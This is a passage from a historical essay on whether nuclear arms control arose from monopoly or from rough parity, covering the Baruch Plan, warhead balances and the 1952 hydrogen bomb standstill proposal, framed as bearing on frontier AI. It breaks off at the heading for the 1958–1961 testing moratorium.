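# Whether nuclear arms control arose from monopoly or from rough parity, and what that suggests about AI

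## What monopoly, superiority and parity mean

Nuclear arms control is the effort of rival states to limit, by agreement, the nuclear weapons they build, test, deploy or spread. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed at the United Nations that an international authority take charge of atomic energy worldwide. The Soviet Union opposed the plan, and it failed. By May 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles. That month the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against ballistic missiles, and SALT I, an interim agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers.

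This contrast might suggest a rule that a monopoly prevents restraint and rough parity makes it possible. Whether the rule looks true depends on what a writer means by "parity" and "restraint", since each word covers several different things. If the rule holds, it bears on other technologies in which one state might pull far ahead, such as frontier AI (the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time).

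### The two claims

The first claim is that rivals sign serious arms control agreements only when they are roughly equal. In *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control 1899–1987*, a master's thesis at the College of William and Mary, Morriss (1990) reviews nine decades of Russian and Soviet policy and concludes that parity of military capabilities was the necessary condition for Moscow to sign. He argues that a weaker Soviet Union would negotiate while it built up its forces. He also notes that Soviet interest in an agreement declined in the late 1950s, when the country briefly seemed to lead in intercontinental missiles. On this view, neither a weaker side hoping to catch up nor a stronger side protecting its lead will sign. Morriss thinks political will is also necessary, and among the remaining causes he gives most weight to the pressure to move money from the Soviet military to the civilian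 economy.

Pilat (1988) reaches a similar view by examining Soviet aims in *Arms Control and Soviet Grand Strategy*, a paper from the Los Alamos laboratory's Center for National Security Studies. Pilat argues that under the American monopoly, Moscow used disarmament proposals to blunt the American advantage while it worked on its own bomb, and could not accept any plan that would make its inferiority permanent. It did not want limits on the forces at the centre of the rivalry until the SALT talks. Pilat also argues that the Soviet Union set out to end the American monopoly and then American superiority, rather than simply holding out for parity, as the usual account has it. A state with that aim might stop at equality or keep going, and Pilat doubted in 1988 that Moscow was still content with parity, if it ever had been.

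The rival claim is that a leader can secure restraint or safely accept it. A leader might secure an agreement because it has more to offer and more to threaten with. It might accept one because it can give up part of its advantage and still be safe, which an equal cannot do so easily. In 1946 the United States offered to give up the only atomic bombs in existence, which no equal could have offered. The offer failed, which counts against the claim but does not refute it, since the claim is only that a leader *can* get an agreement.

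One clear case of a serious agreement signed under lopsided superiority would refute the strong form of the first claim and establish the second. Most people who invoke parity probably mean only that it makes agreement more likely. No single case can settle this weaker version, which matters most to anyone deciding whether to seek a lead.

### Counting the balance

A state has a monopoly when it alone has the weapon. The American monopoly ran from 1945 to August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Superiority means both sides have the weapon, but one has far more of it or far better forces. Rough parity means neither side has an overall advantage it could use, though their forces may differ in makeup.

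A decisive lead is an advantage large enough to let its holder impose its will on rivals, and a monopoly does not necessarily provide one. In 1946 the United States had only about a dozen bombs, and Pilat notes that the Soviet Union had superior conventional forces. The Soviet government rejected the American plan and continued its own bomb programme, which suggests that the United States could not dictate to it.

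Total warheads are the simplest measure of the balance.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | American per Soviet warhead | Usual name for the balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 11 | 0 | – | American monopoly |
| 1949 | 235 | 1 | 235 | Monopoly ends in August |
| 1963 | 28,133 | 4,238 | 6.6 | American superiority |
| 1972 | 26,516 | 14,478 | 1.8 | Rough parity |
| 1986 | 23,317 | 45,000 | 0.5 | Rough parity |

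The American figures from 1963 onwards are official and come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The rest are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who for years wrote the Nuclear Notebook column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Their estimates appear in a table that the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP reposted as *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. Their early American numbers are probably too high. Another table, *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, which matches the official American count exactly for 1965, 1975 and 1985, lists 2,422 American warheads in 1955, compared with 3,057 in Norris and Kristensen's table.

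The Soviet figure for 1986 may also need to be reduced. The Brookings Institution's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) estimates that 4,277 Soviet warheads were awaiting dismantlement that year, a category that the official American count leaves out. If the 45,000 includes them, the comparable figure is about 40,700. Estimates like these also change when secret information becomes public. In *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, Kristensen and Norris (2013) put the British peak in the 1970s at about 500 warheads, up from 350 in their earlier table. None of these corrections changes which country was ahead in any row.

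The answer does depend on which warheads are counted. In 1972 the United States had nearly twice as many warheads in total as the Soviet Union, which does not look like parity. But many of those were short-range weapons that could not reach the other superpower's territory from home. Strategic warheads, which are carried on long-range bombers, intercontinental missiles and submarine missiles, are a better guide to what each side could do to the other. Counting only these makes the American lead in 1963 look larger, at roughly twelve to one instead of less than seven to one. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945–1996* (Norris and Cochran 1997) counts 608 Soviet strategic warheads for that year, and *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, lists 7,098 American ones.

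By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had slightly more warheads of all kinds, about 25,400 to 24,400, but the United States had more strategic warheads. The Pentagon's published count of strategic warheads for 1 January 1979, which Norris and Cochran reproduce, was 9,200 American to 5,000 Soviet. Total Soviet megatonnage was considerably higher than American in the later Cold War, according to the National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997). Our World in Data's *Estimated share of nuclear warhead stockpiles* (2026) warns that a warhead count treats a small battlefield weapon and a city-destroying bomb as equals.

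The governments disagreed too. Morriss writes that in the early 1980s NATO saw Soviet superiority in Europe, while Moscow saw a parity that new American missiles and technology threatened to upset.

A writer who chooses how to measure parity after an agreement is made can find parity of something behind almost any agreement. This is usually an innocent mistake, and Morriss comes close to making it. He argues that the two sides reached parity in nuclear explosives by the mid-1950s, and that this parity made possible the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty (which he mistakenly calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty). But by any ordinary count, the United States was superior. The Soviet Union had about 200 warheads in 1955 to more than 2,400 American ones, and in 1963 it was still behind by more than six to one.

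Morriss may mean that the Soviet Union had enough bombs by then to do terrible damage, so the extra American ones gave Washington less of an advantage than their number suggests. That is reasonable, but it describes sufficiency rather than equality and needs a separate concept.

### Second-strike capability

A state has a second-strike capability when it can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker in return. Three quantities determine whether it can. Let *N* be the number of warheads it has that can reach the attacker, *s* the share of them that survives the attack, and *p* the share of the survivors that gets past the attacker's defences. The number that arrives is then

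*R* = *N* × *s* × *p*

and the state has a second-strike capability if *R* is at least as large as the number needed to destroy the attacker.

Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of Soviet strategic warheads would have survived an American attack and that half of those would have reached their targets. The 608 warheads of 1963 would have caused about 30 explosions in the United States, and the 2,550 that Norris and Cochran count for 1972 would have caused about 128. The size of the American arsenal is not in the formula, so it matters only if additional American weapons lower *s* by destroying more Soviet warheads before launch.

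Two unequal arsenals can therefore amount to rough parity. Once each side can destroy the other even after being hit, the side with more warheads cannot use its advantage without inviting its own destruction. Equal arsenals that could not survive an attack would be a dangerous kind of parity, because whoever fired first would win.

How much of a nuclear force would survive an attack depends on how it is operated as well as on its hardware, and warhead counts don't capture either. During the Cold War, according to Norris and Cochran, the United States kept 60 to 65 percent of its missile submarines at sea, where an attacker would struggle to find them, and about 30 percent of its bombers on alert. The Soviet Union kept only 15 to 20 percent of its missile submarines at sea and no bombers on alert. It relied on land-based missiles, more than 80 percent of which it could fire within minutes.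 Those missiles were safest if Moscow launched them before the attack landed.

The formula also explains why weapons that look defensive alarmed arms controllers. An anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, is designed to destroy incoming warheads, which lowers the other side's *p*. A MIRV is a missile carrying several warheads that can each hit a different target. It can lower the other side's *s*, because one missile can threaten several missiles still in their silos. Either weapon could undo parity based on retaliation, even if neither side's warhead total changed.

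### Proposals, talks, agreements and restraint

"Arms control succeeded" can mean that someone made a proposal, that the parties held talks, that they signed an agreement, or that they showed restraint for a long time. The balance of power may affect each of these differently.

Arms control proposals are easy to make, and the weaker side has often made them. Tsar Nicholas II called for a disarmament conference in 1898 because, Morriss argues, Russia was falling behind Germany and Austria-Hungary and could not afford to keep up. Joining talks is also weak evidence that a state wants an agreement. Morriss sorts Soviet attitudes into four kinds: staying away from talks, talking without meaning to agree, talking seriously, and signing. He places the Soviet Union of 1945 to 1955 in the second group. A monopoly therefore did not prevent proposals or talks, and if it prevented anything, it prevented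 a signed agreement.

Pilat lists several nuclear-age agreements from before SALT, including the test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and calls them peripheral to the strategic relationship. He mentions the 1963 hotline alongside them, though it limits no weapons and is better described as a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces misunderstanding. The word "meaningful" similarly excludes lesser agreements from Morriss's thesis. It is fair to say that parity was necessary for limits on the central strategic forces, but much less fair to say that it was necessary for arms control in general and then set aside every agreement that does not fit.

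Lasting restraint is even harder to attribute to a signed agreement. At the Hague conference of 1899, most of the major powers accepted a ban on asphyxiating gas that the Russian delegation had sponsored from a position of weakness, but Germany released chlorine at Ypres in 1915. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first SALT limits on weapons in 1972, and by 1986 the Soviet stockpile had roughly tripled and Soviet strategic warheads had quadrupled to 10,212. Both might have grown faster without SALT, so the increase does not show that the agreement was useless, but it was not restraint in warheads. Restraint can also occur without an agreement. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and had fallen by more than 5,000 by 1971, the year before SALT was signed. Some of that decline surely came from retiring old weapons rather than from a decision to hold back,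 and the totals alone do not show how much.

### Why two cases cannot settle it

Much besides the nuclear balance changed between 1946 and 1972. Nixon and Brezhnev were in power instead of Truman and Stalin, and nuclear weapons were carried by missiles and submarines as well as bombers. The American plan of 1946 depended on international inspection, which the Soviet Union refused, but by 1972 each side could photograph the other's missile sites from space. Soviet relations with China had also broken down, and the two countries fought along their border in 1969, shortly before the SALT talks opened that year.

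Morriss considers six possible causes of Soviet policy: relative military strength, the economy, domestic politics, propaganda, fear of nuclear war, and China. If all six differed between two cases, any of 63 combinations of one or more causes could explain the different results, and two cases are too few to tell which is right. His longer time span helps somewhat, but his cases are not independent, since Soviet leaders learned from earlier negotiations and inherited their predecessors' arsenals. He admits to a lack of data points and calls his conclusions "suggestive rather than predictive".

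The biggest problem is that some of the changes happened together. Reconnaissance satellites and Soviet missiles both arrived around 1960, so a historian who credits parity for the agreements of 1972 and one who credits verification can point to the same dates. Separating the two explanations requires agreements from the years in between, when one condition was present without the other, and records of the reasons leaders gave in private. Evidence that a government refused terms because they would have made its inferiority permanent supports the parity claim far better than the fact that it was inferior when it refused.

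## The Baruch Plan under the American monopoly, 1944–1949

The first proposals to control atomic weapons by international agreement came before anyone had built one. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the American bomb project and open talks on controlling atomic energy. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, Bohr wanted a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain how control would work. He thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt had mostly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

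The United States was already well ahead in 1944, but it had no bombs to give up, and it was still allied with the Soviet Union against Germany. Talks then might have gone better than those in 1946, but nobody tried, so there is no way to tell.

In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, warned the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing the basic science, keeping the manufacturing details secret, and letting an international body inspect. In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, Bush proposed proceeding in stages. Countries would first exchange scientific information, then open their mines and plants to inspection, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State James Byrnes took a modified version to Moscow in December, where Stalin agreed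 to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly created it in January 1946.

### Why inspection alone would fail

The United States now needed a detailed plan. Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, which handed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, was its only physicist. The other three were company executives. After more than seven weeks, the group produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

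The consultants began with the obvious scheme, in which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check, but they unanimously concluded that it could not work. A country that makes plutonium for power stations does much of the work needed for a bomb. If countries may legally run plutonium plants, an inspector learns little from finding one and has to work out what its owners intend to do with the plutonium.

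Inspection would also take a large staff. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single gaseous diffusion plant, which separates out the explosive form of uranium. Besides checking meters, the inspectors would have to keep track of where scientists and probably even students were working, which Americans would find as obnoxious as anyone. The job would need good scientists, but they would not want police work. Poor ones would miss things, because nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. Fear would make these problems worse, because a country that suspected its rival of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat as well.

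### What the Authority would own and run

The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. Uranium made this possible because it is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield explosive material, but only with uranium to start the process. If an international body owned all the uranium, anyone else's uranium mine would be illegal whatever its purpose, and nobody would have to guess at motives.

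They called this body the Atomic Development Authority. Its work would have run along the whole chain from ore to explosive:

1. It would survey the world for uranium and thorium, own or lease the deposits, and do all the mining and refining.
2. It would own and operate the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, including the American ones at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State.
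3. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, so that no country could get ahead of it.
4. It would lease treated fuel to countries that wanted research reactors, medical isotopes or electric power.
5. It would inspect those users lightly, often through engineers who came to give technical help, and it might ask an international court for access to a suspicious site elsewhere.

The leasing scheme's weak point was its reliance on "denaturing" the fuel, which meant mixing in another isotope so that the fuel would run a reactor but not explode. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a country could undo this, but thought it would take two or three years to turn the fuel from one power reactor into a few weapons. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, called the idea impractical as soon as the report came out. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the critics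 were right. The Authority might therefore have struggled to keep fuel from "safe" reactors out of weapons even if every government had signed.

The consultants also meant to create a kind of parity. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. If the system collapsed and one country seized the plants on its soil, its rivals could seize theirs to avoid falling behind. As things stood, the consultants wrote, other nations had no protection from the American bomb except America's peaceful intentions or secret programmes of their own. On this view, a monopoly need not prevent an agreement, because the agreement would replace the monopoly with a balance.

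But the balance would come only at the end. The United States would release its knowledge in stages, starting with what the UN Commission needed to discuss the plan. Acheson's committee estimated that the first stage might save a capable rival up to one year out of five. The committee also stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority began operating, a decision Washington would make later.

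### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and rewrote parts of it. In his speech to the UN Commission on 14 June 1946, now known as *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he kept the Authority and the spreading of plants around the world. He was vaguer than the report about who would own the mines, and wanted to disturb private industry as little as possible.

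Baruch's biggest addition was a demand that violators face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment," with no country able to veto it. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block any penalty, including one against itself. Baruch argued that there would be no time for long debates, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

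Baruch also proposed that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft treaty that reversed the order. Countries would ban the production and use of atomic weapons at once and destroy every existing bomb within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. Two UN committees would handle information exchange and compliance, overseen by the Security Council with the veto intact.

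| Issue | Acheson–Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June | Gromyko, 19 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | Authority owns and runs them | Authority controls them; ownership varies | No international ownership |
| Enrichment plants and plutonium reactors | Authority owns and runs them | Authority manages them and owns the product | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Given up at a later stage, not fixed | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months |
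| Violations | Early warning, so that others can respond | Punishment without a veto | National laws; Security Council veto stays |

The veto took up far more of the argument than it deserved. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, all pointed out that it hardly mattered, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war, and other countries could go to war without the Security Council's permission. Their argument is convincing about punishment, but less so about the daily business of the Authority, which would decide which mines to open and where to put reactors, for example. The Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes on these questions. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought that any such organisation would in practice be American.

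*Atomic Energy Control*, a New Zealand newspaper report from August 1946, said that Gromyko called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated and insisted that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. The Soviet position softened in the autumn. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin for permission to propose "special inspection bodies" within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later.

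On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In a cable sent that evening, the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) listed Gromyko's main objections: that the report did not place the control system under the Security Council, that its veto proposals amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons ought to come first. He wanted to go through the American proposals item by item, which the Australians took as a wish to discard six months of work.

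The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, so its abstention amounted to a refusal. The Council sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the U.S. Department of Energy's technical information office, judges that the plan had effectively failed by then. In May 1948, the Commission admitted that it was deadlocked.

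### The sequencing problem

The American and Soviet governments had both publicly accepted the goal of a world without national atomic bombs and with some international control. They disagreed about the order of the steps, and the order mattered because either plan might break down partway through.

If the Baruch Plan had collapsed after its first stage, a survey of uranium and thorium, the United States would have learned a great deal about Soviet uranium and still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have walked away then having given up very little. Barnard and colleagues had reassured American readers with much the same feature of their own plan, writing that if it broke down at any time during the transition, the United States would be in a favourable position.

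Wallace made the Soviet case to Truman. He said Moscow had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States had bombs, factories, bombers and bases around the world. Yet it was asking the Soviet Union to show both cards at once, after which Washington would decide whether to continue the game.

If Gromyko's treaty had taken effect and collapsed after three months, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no reliable way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any, while the Soviet army remained much the strongest in Europe. But the United States would still have had its scientists and plants, and could have rebuilt a small stockpile. The Soviet Union could never have regained the secrecy it would have lost to inspections under the Baruch Plan. Each side was asking the other to give up its protection first, but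 the Soviet loss would have been harder to reverse.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report left room for a compromise by treating many different schedules as workable and leaving the choice to negotiators. The United States might, for example, have stopped making bombs on the day the survey of Soviet uranium began. Under Baruch's plan, production would end only once the control system was working. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, objected to this in its first detailed attack on the plan, asking why the Americans should go on making bombs through most of the process.

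The monopoly did the most damage here. Two countries with similar arsenals can scrap their weapons in matching steps, and if the process fails, neither is much worse off than the other. In 1946 the United States had bombs and the Soviet Union had only secrets and an army, so no single step was an even trade. An uneven trade can still be worth making, but only if both sides want an agreement enough to accept some risk, and it is doubtful that either did.

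### Explanations for the failure

#### Stalin's bomb programme

Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway finds from cables between Stalin and Molotov in late 1946 that both men paid close attention to the Soviet position at the UN. He warns that this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to stop the United States from turning its monopoly into political gains, and criticising the American plan while offering a respectable alternative would serve that purpose without any agreement.

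The Soviet shift on inspection that autumn fits this reading, because it seems to have been more a response to criticism than a change in conviction. Skobel'tsyn had warned in October that the Soviet position looked weak because Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. When Molotov asked to add inspection to the Soviet proposals, he told Stalin it was because the Americans were attacking its absence.

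The private record supports the view that Stalin would not sign. The parity argument also requires that he refused *because* the plan would have made Soviet inferiority permanent, and the private record is much weaker evidence for that. Molotov came close to saying this in October 1946, when he condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. But he was speaking publicly, to the General Assembly, and would have had reason to say it whatever Stalin's motives were. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up his.

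#### A closed society

Stalin firmly opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union because they might weaken the regime's control and would learn where the atomic plants were, which would help anyone who wanted to bomb them. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection scheme that would have given the United States enough information without looking to Moscow like a threat to its existence. The fear of losing political control had little to do with the balance of bombs and would have existed under parity too. The American monopoly did worsen the fear of attack, because without bombs of its own the Soviet Union could not threaten atomic retaliation if someone attacked the plants inspectors had found.

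#### American secrecy and half-hearted support

Zaidi and Dafoe base their account of American motives largely on Gregg Herken's history *The Winning Weapon*. Many officials thought that even a short monopoly gave the United States diplomatic power, and saw no reason to bargain it away. Baruch said in his speech that a country would need more than words before giving up "any winning weapons". Military leaders opposed international control, and Groves held that the bomb could be given up only when someone had found a way to outlaw war itself. Baruch and his team wanted a deal that required no substantial American compromise, and they lost interest in any deal when they could not get one. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda.

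Some historians suspect that Baruch designed the plan to be refused, but his speech alone does not show it. A president could sincerely want working controls in place before he disarmed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. The condition was demanding but unsurprising for a country whose wartime secrets had been leaking to Moscow.

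Secrecy also made international control harder to discuss. Officials feared that even talking about it would give away technical facts or reveal how few bombs the United States had. Much of the public believed in a single "atomic secret" that the government could keep or give away, and scientists failed to persuade people that no such secret existed.

#### The quarrel over Europe

The two governments were also quarrelling over almost everything else, including Poland, Romania, Germany and then Iran, where Soviet troops missed their deadline to leave in March 1946. Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech that month, and news of a Soviet spy ring broke as the consultants were finishing their report. These disputes made the bomb more valuable to Washington, because the American army had shrunk quickly after the war and the bomb seemed the cheapest way to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

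#### The monopoly itself

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were at work and removing one would probably not have changed the result. They think better policymaking in Washington would not have rescued the plan. They list five large changes that might have done so:

- The Soviet Union accepts a junior place in the world, perhaps because Stalin dies in 1945.
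- The two countries have fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
- They have parity in both nuclear and conventional forces.
- Their leaders worry far more about a long arms race.
- The United States stops the Soviet programme by force or coercion.

This list includes both rival claims about power. Parity might have helped, but only if it covered armies as well as bombs, and an American lead might have helped if the United States had been able and willing to use it ruthlessly. Zaidi and Dafoe do not say how likely any of these was to work, and they admit knowing much more about American decisions than Soviet ones.

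If any of several causes would have been enough to defeat the Baruch Plan, its failure is weaker evidence that monopoly hinders arms control than people usually think. The monopoly clearly made the bargain harder to design and encouraged Washington to wait. But Stalin's distrust of inspectors and the struggle over Europe might well have prevented an agreement even between equals. The Soviet bomb programme was also a cause, but not one wholly separate from the monopoly, since Stalin sped it up after the United States had shown at Hiroshima what a bomb could do.

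### Was the monopoly a decisive lead?

A decisive lead would have let the United States impose its terms, and several Americans hoped at first that the bomb might give it something like that power. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought for a time that Washington could demand more liberal government inside the Soviet Union in exchange for atomic information. Byrnes had expected the bomb to help him deal with Moscow, and he came to support international control in late 1945 partly because it had not helped.

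The American arsenal was tiny. In January 1946 war planners assumed they had 196 bombs, when they had around seven. Secrecy was so tight that Truman did not have a clear figure, and he was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of that year and about 50 in 1948. It also had trouble assembling and delivering them, and its planners struggled to find targets because they did not know where most Soviet atomic sites were.

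The Soviet Union was far stronger on the ground, with 175 divisions even after demobilising. Western governments had about 375,000 occupation troops in Germany and Austria, and another 400,000 soldiers elsewhere in Western Europe outside Britain. A few atomic bombs could have destroyed Soviet cities but could not have stopped the Red Army from occupying much of Europe in response.

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a Congressional Research Service study, calls the bomb "an unusable weapon" for influencing the politics of those years. Events support this view. While only the United States had the bomb, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Hungary became Communist People's Republics, and in 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The bomb may have deterred something worse, such as an invasion of Western Europe, but deterring an invasion takes much less power than dictating an arms control agreement.

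#### How long would it last?

The value of a monopoly depends on how long its holder expects to keep it, and American estimates varied widely. Bush and Conant's estimate of four years, counted from September 1944, put the end of the monopoly in 1948. Barnard and colleagues expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years, and wrote that competent physicists everywhere already knew the basic science.

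Groves was much more confident. He believed that the Soviet Union had only low-grade uranium and would need a revolution in extraction techniques to exploit it quickly. As late as 1948 he compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Many officials shared his view. One American war plan, Pincher, assumed that the monopoly would most probably last until 1956.

The disagreement affected policy. A fairly generous deal made sense if Bush and Conant were right, because the United States would be giving up a monopoly it would soon lose anyway. If Groves was right, it could wait for better terms. Most policymakers looked no more than about ten years ahead and expected the United States to keep its lead throughout, so an arms race did not frighten them much.

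#### Proposals to use it

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Generals including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, known as a pacifist, called on the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. A man who heard one of his speeches remembered him arguing for an attack while the Soviet Union still had no bomb.

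Russell's argument, as that listener reported it, was that the two powers would fight sooner or later, and that a war after both had the bomb would be far worse than one before. This depends on the premise that war was coming anyway, and the Cold War ended without one. Even someone who accepted that premise in 1948 would have had to explain how 50 bombs and an outnumbered army could force Stalin to give in without intolerable losses. According to crude estimates of the time, a general war would have killed millions of Soviets and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies, and the Soviet army would have occupied Europe for at least a year.

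No president issued such an ultimatum. The public was tired of war, and many officials thought that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union. People who were overconfident that the monopoly would last for years also saw no reason to rush, and some even opposed building a system to detect Soviet tests. Zaidi and Dafoe think that good intelligence about the Soviet programme might have made a strike a realistic option. Public support for a preventive war began to grow appreciably only after 1950, when the monopoly was already over.

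### The end of the monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. It surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. It came about a year later than Bush and Conant had estimated, but less than three and a half years after the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, sooner than even the report's shortest estimate. The test ended the monopoly that Baruch had offered to trade, but the United States, with more than 100 bombs that year, was still ahead.

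The American and Soviet governments had hardly moved from their positions of June 1946 when the talks stopped in November 1949. After more than three years of negotiation, one speaker in the UN General Assembly was still objecting that the Soviet proposal called for a ban on atomic weapons without any effective way to enforce it. Wu counts the Soviet bomb among the things that made the talks harder.

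## The first nuclear agreements under American superiority, 1950–1968

The contrast between 1946 and 1972 leaves out two decades in which both countries had nuclear weapons but the United States had far more. American and Soviet diplomats signed several agreements in those years, which counts against the view that only equals sign them. They also failed to agree on many other issues, and one of the most ambitious ideas of the period was never presented to the Soviet government.

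### A standstill on the hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet test, Truman had to decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb, which uses nuclear fusion and can be up to a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. He decided on 31 January 1950 in a seven-minute meeting. He asked whether the Russians could build one, his advisers nodded, and he said that in that case the United States had no choice but to build it.

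Three months earlier, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi had suggested that the United States instead invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. Nobody could be sure of having a working hydrogen bomb without testing one, and other countries could detect a test from a distance, as the United States had just detected the Soviet atomic test. The United States could therefore check the pledge without sending inspectors into the Soviet Union, so long as the two countries made it before either had tested. McGeorge Bundy, who later advised Kennedy and Johnson on national security, told the story in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He found no record that anyone had asked the two men to develop their idea, and nobody presented it to Truman.

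The idea came back in 1952, when the State Department set up a panel on disarmament with Oppenheimer as chairman, Vannevar Bush among its members and Bundy as secretary. The first American hydrogen bomb test was due on 1 November. The panel wanted to postpone it and favoured an agreement that neither country would test. It argued that a successful American test would prove that the weapon was possible and push Soviet scientists to match it. It also argued that hydrogen bombs on both sides might hurt the United States more, because America and its allies had more large targets to lose, and that the United States was far enough ahead in atomic bombs to risk waiting. This last argument is a clear statement of the claim that a leader can safely accept restraint.

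The panel's witnesses disagreed about how Moscow would react. In the minutes that accompany Bundy's *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (1952), a specialist on the Soviet Union saw no reason for delay, since he expected the Soviet government to pursue such weapons whatever the Americans did. A scientist replied that American success was bound to stimulate the Soviet programme, which might not have gone ahead by itself. He was probably wrong to doubt that it would have gone ahead, since thirty years later Bundy could find no evidence that the Soviet government had ever hesitated.

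The minutes also show that views on cheating had changed since the Baruch Plan. In the late 1940s, two or three hidden bombs had seemed enough to decide a war, so no inspection seemed good enough. By 1952 no responsible American military leader believed that so few bombs could be decisive. Two technical experts told the panel that a few hundred observers with wide access could make sure the Soviet Union had no major secret programme. The change probably came more from the size of arsenals than from their equality, since a country with hundreds of bombs has less to fear from a rival's hidden dozen. A large lead can make a treaty easier to verify, because the country ahead can tolerate some cheating.

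Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, opposed a standstill. He thought Soviet scientists would use it to catch up and then test anyway, and that the United States might not always detect tests from outside the Soviet Union. He also thought an American hydrogen bomb might intimidate Moscow into accepting disarmament. Acheson, by now secretary of state, and Robert Lovett, the secretary of defence, dismissed the panel's proposal in October, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers on it. Truman never saw the proposal. The American test took place on 1 November, and the Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb the following August. The disarmament agreement Nitze had hoped for did not follow.

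Waiting might have done the United States little harm. The physicist Herbert York later compared the two programmes and concluded that, even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, they would have had time to catch up, and their much larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected them meanwhile. Bundy accepted this on technical grounds but thought a president who tried it would have suffered terrible political damage. The United States was far enough ahead to risk a standstill, but its lead did not make one attractive. We don't know whether Stalin would have agreed, because nobody proposed a standstill to him.

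### The testing moratorium, 1958–1961

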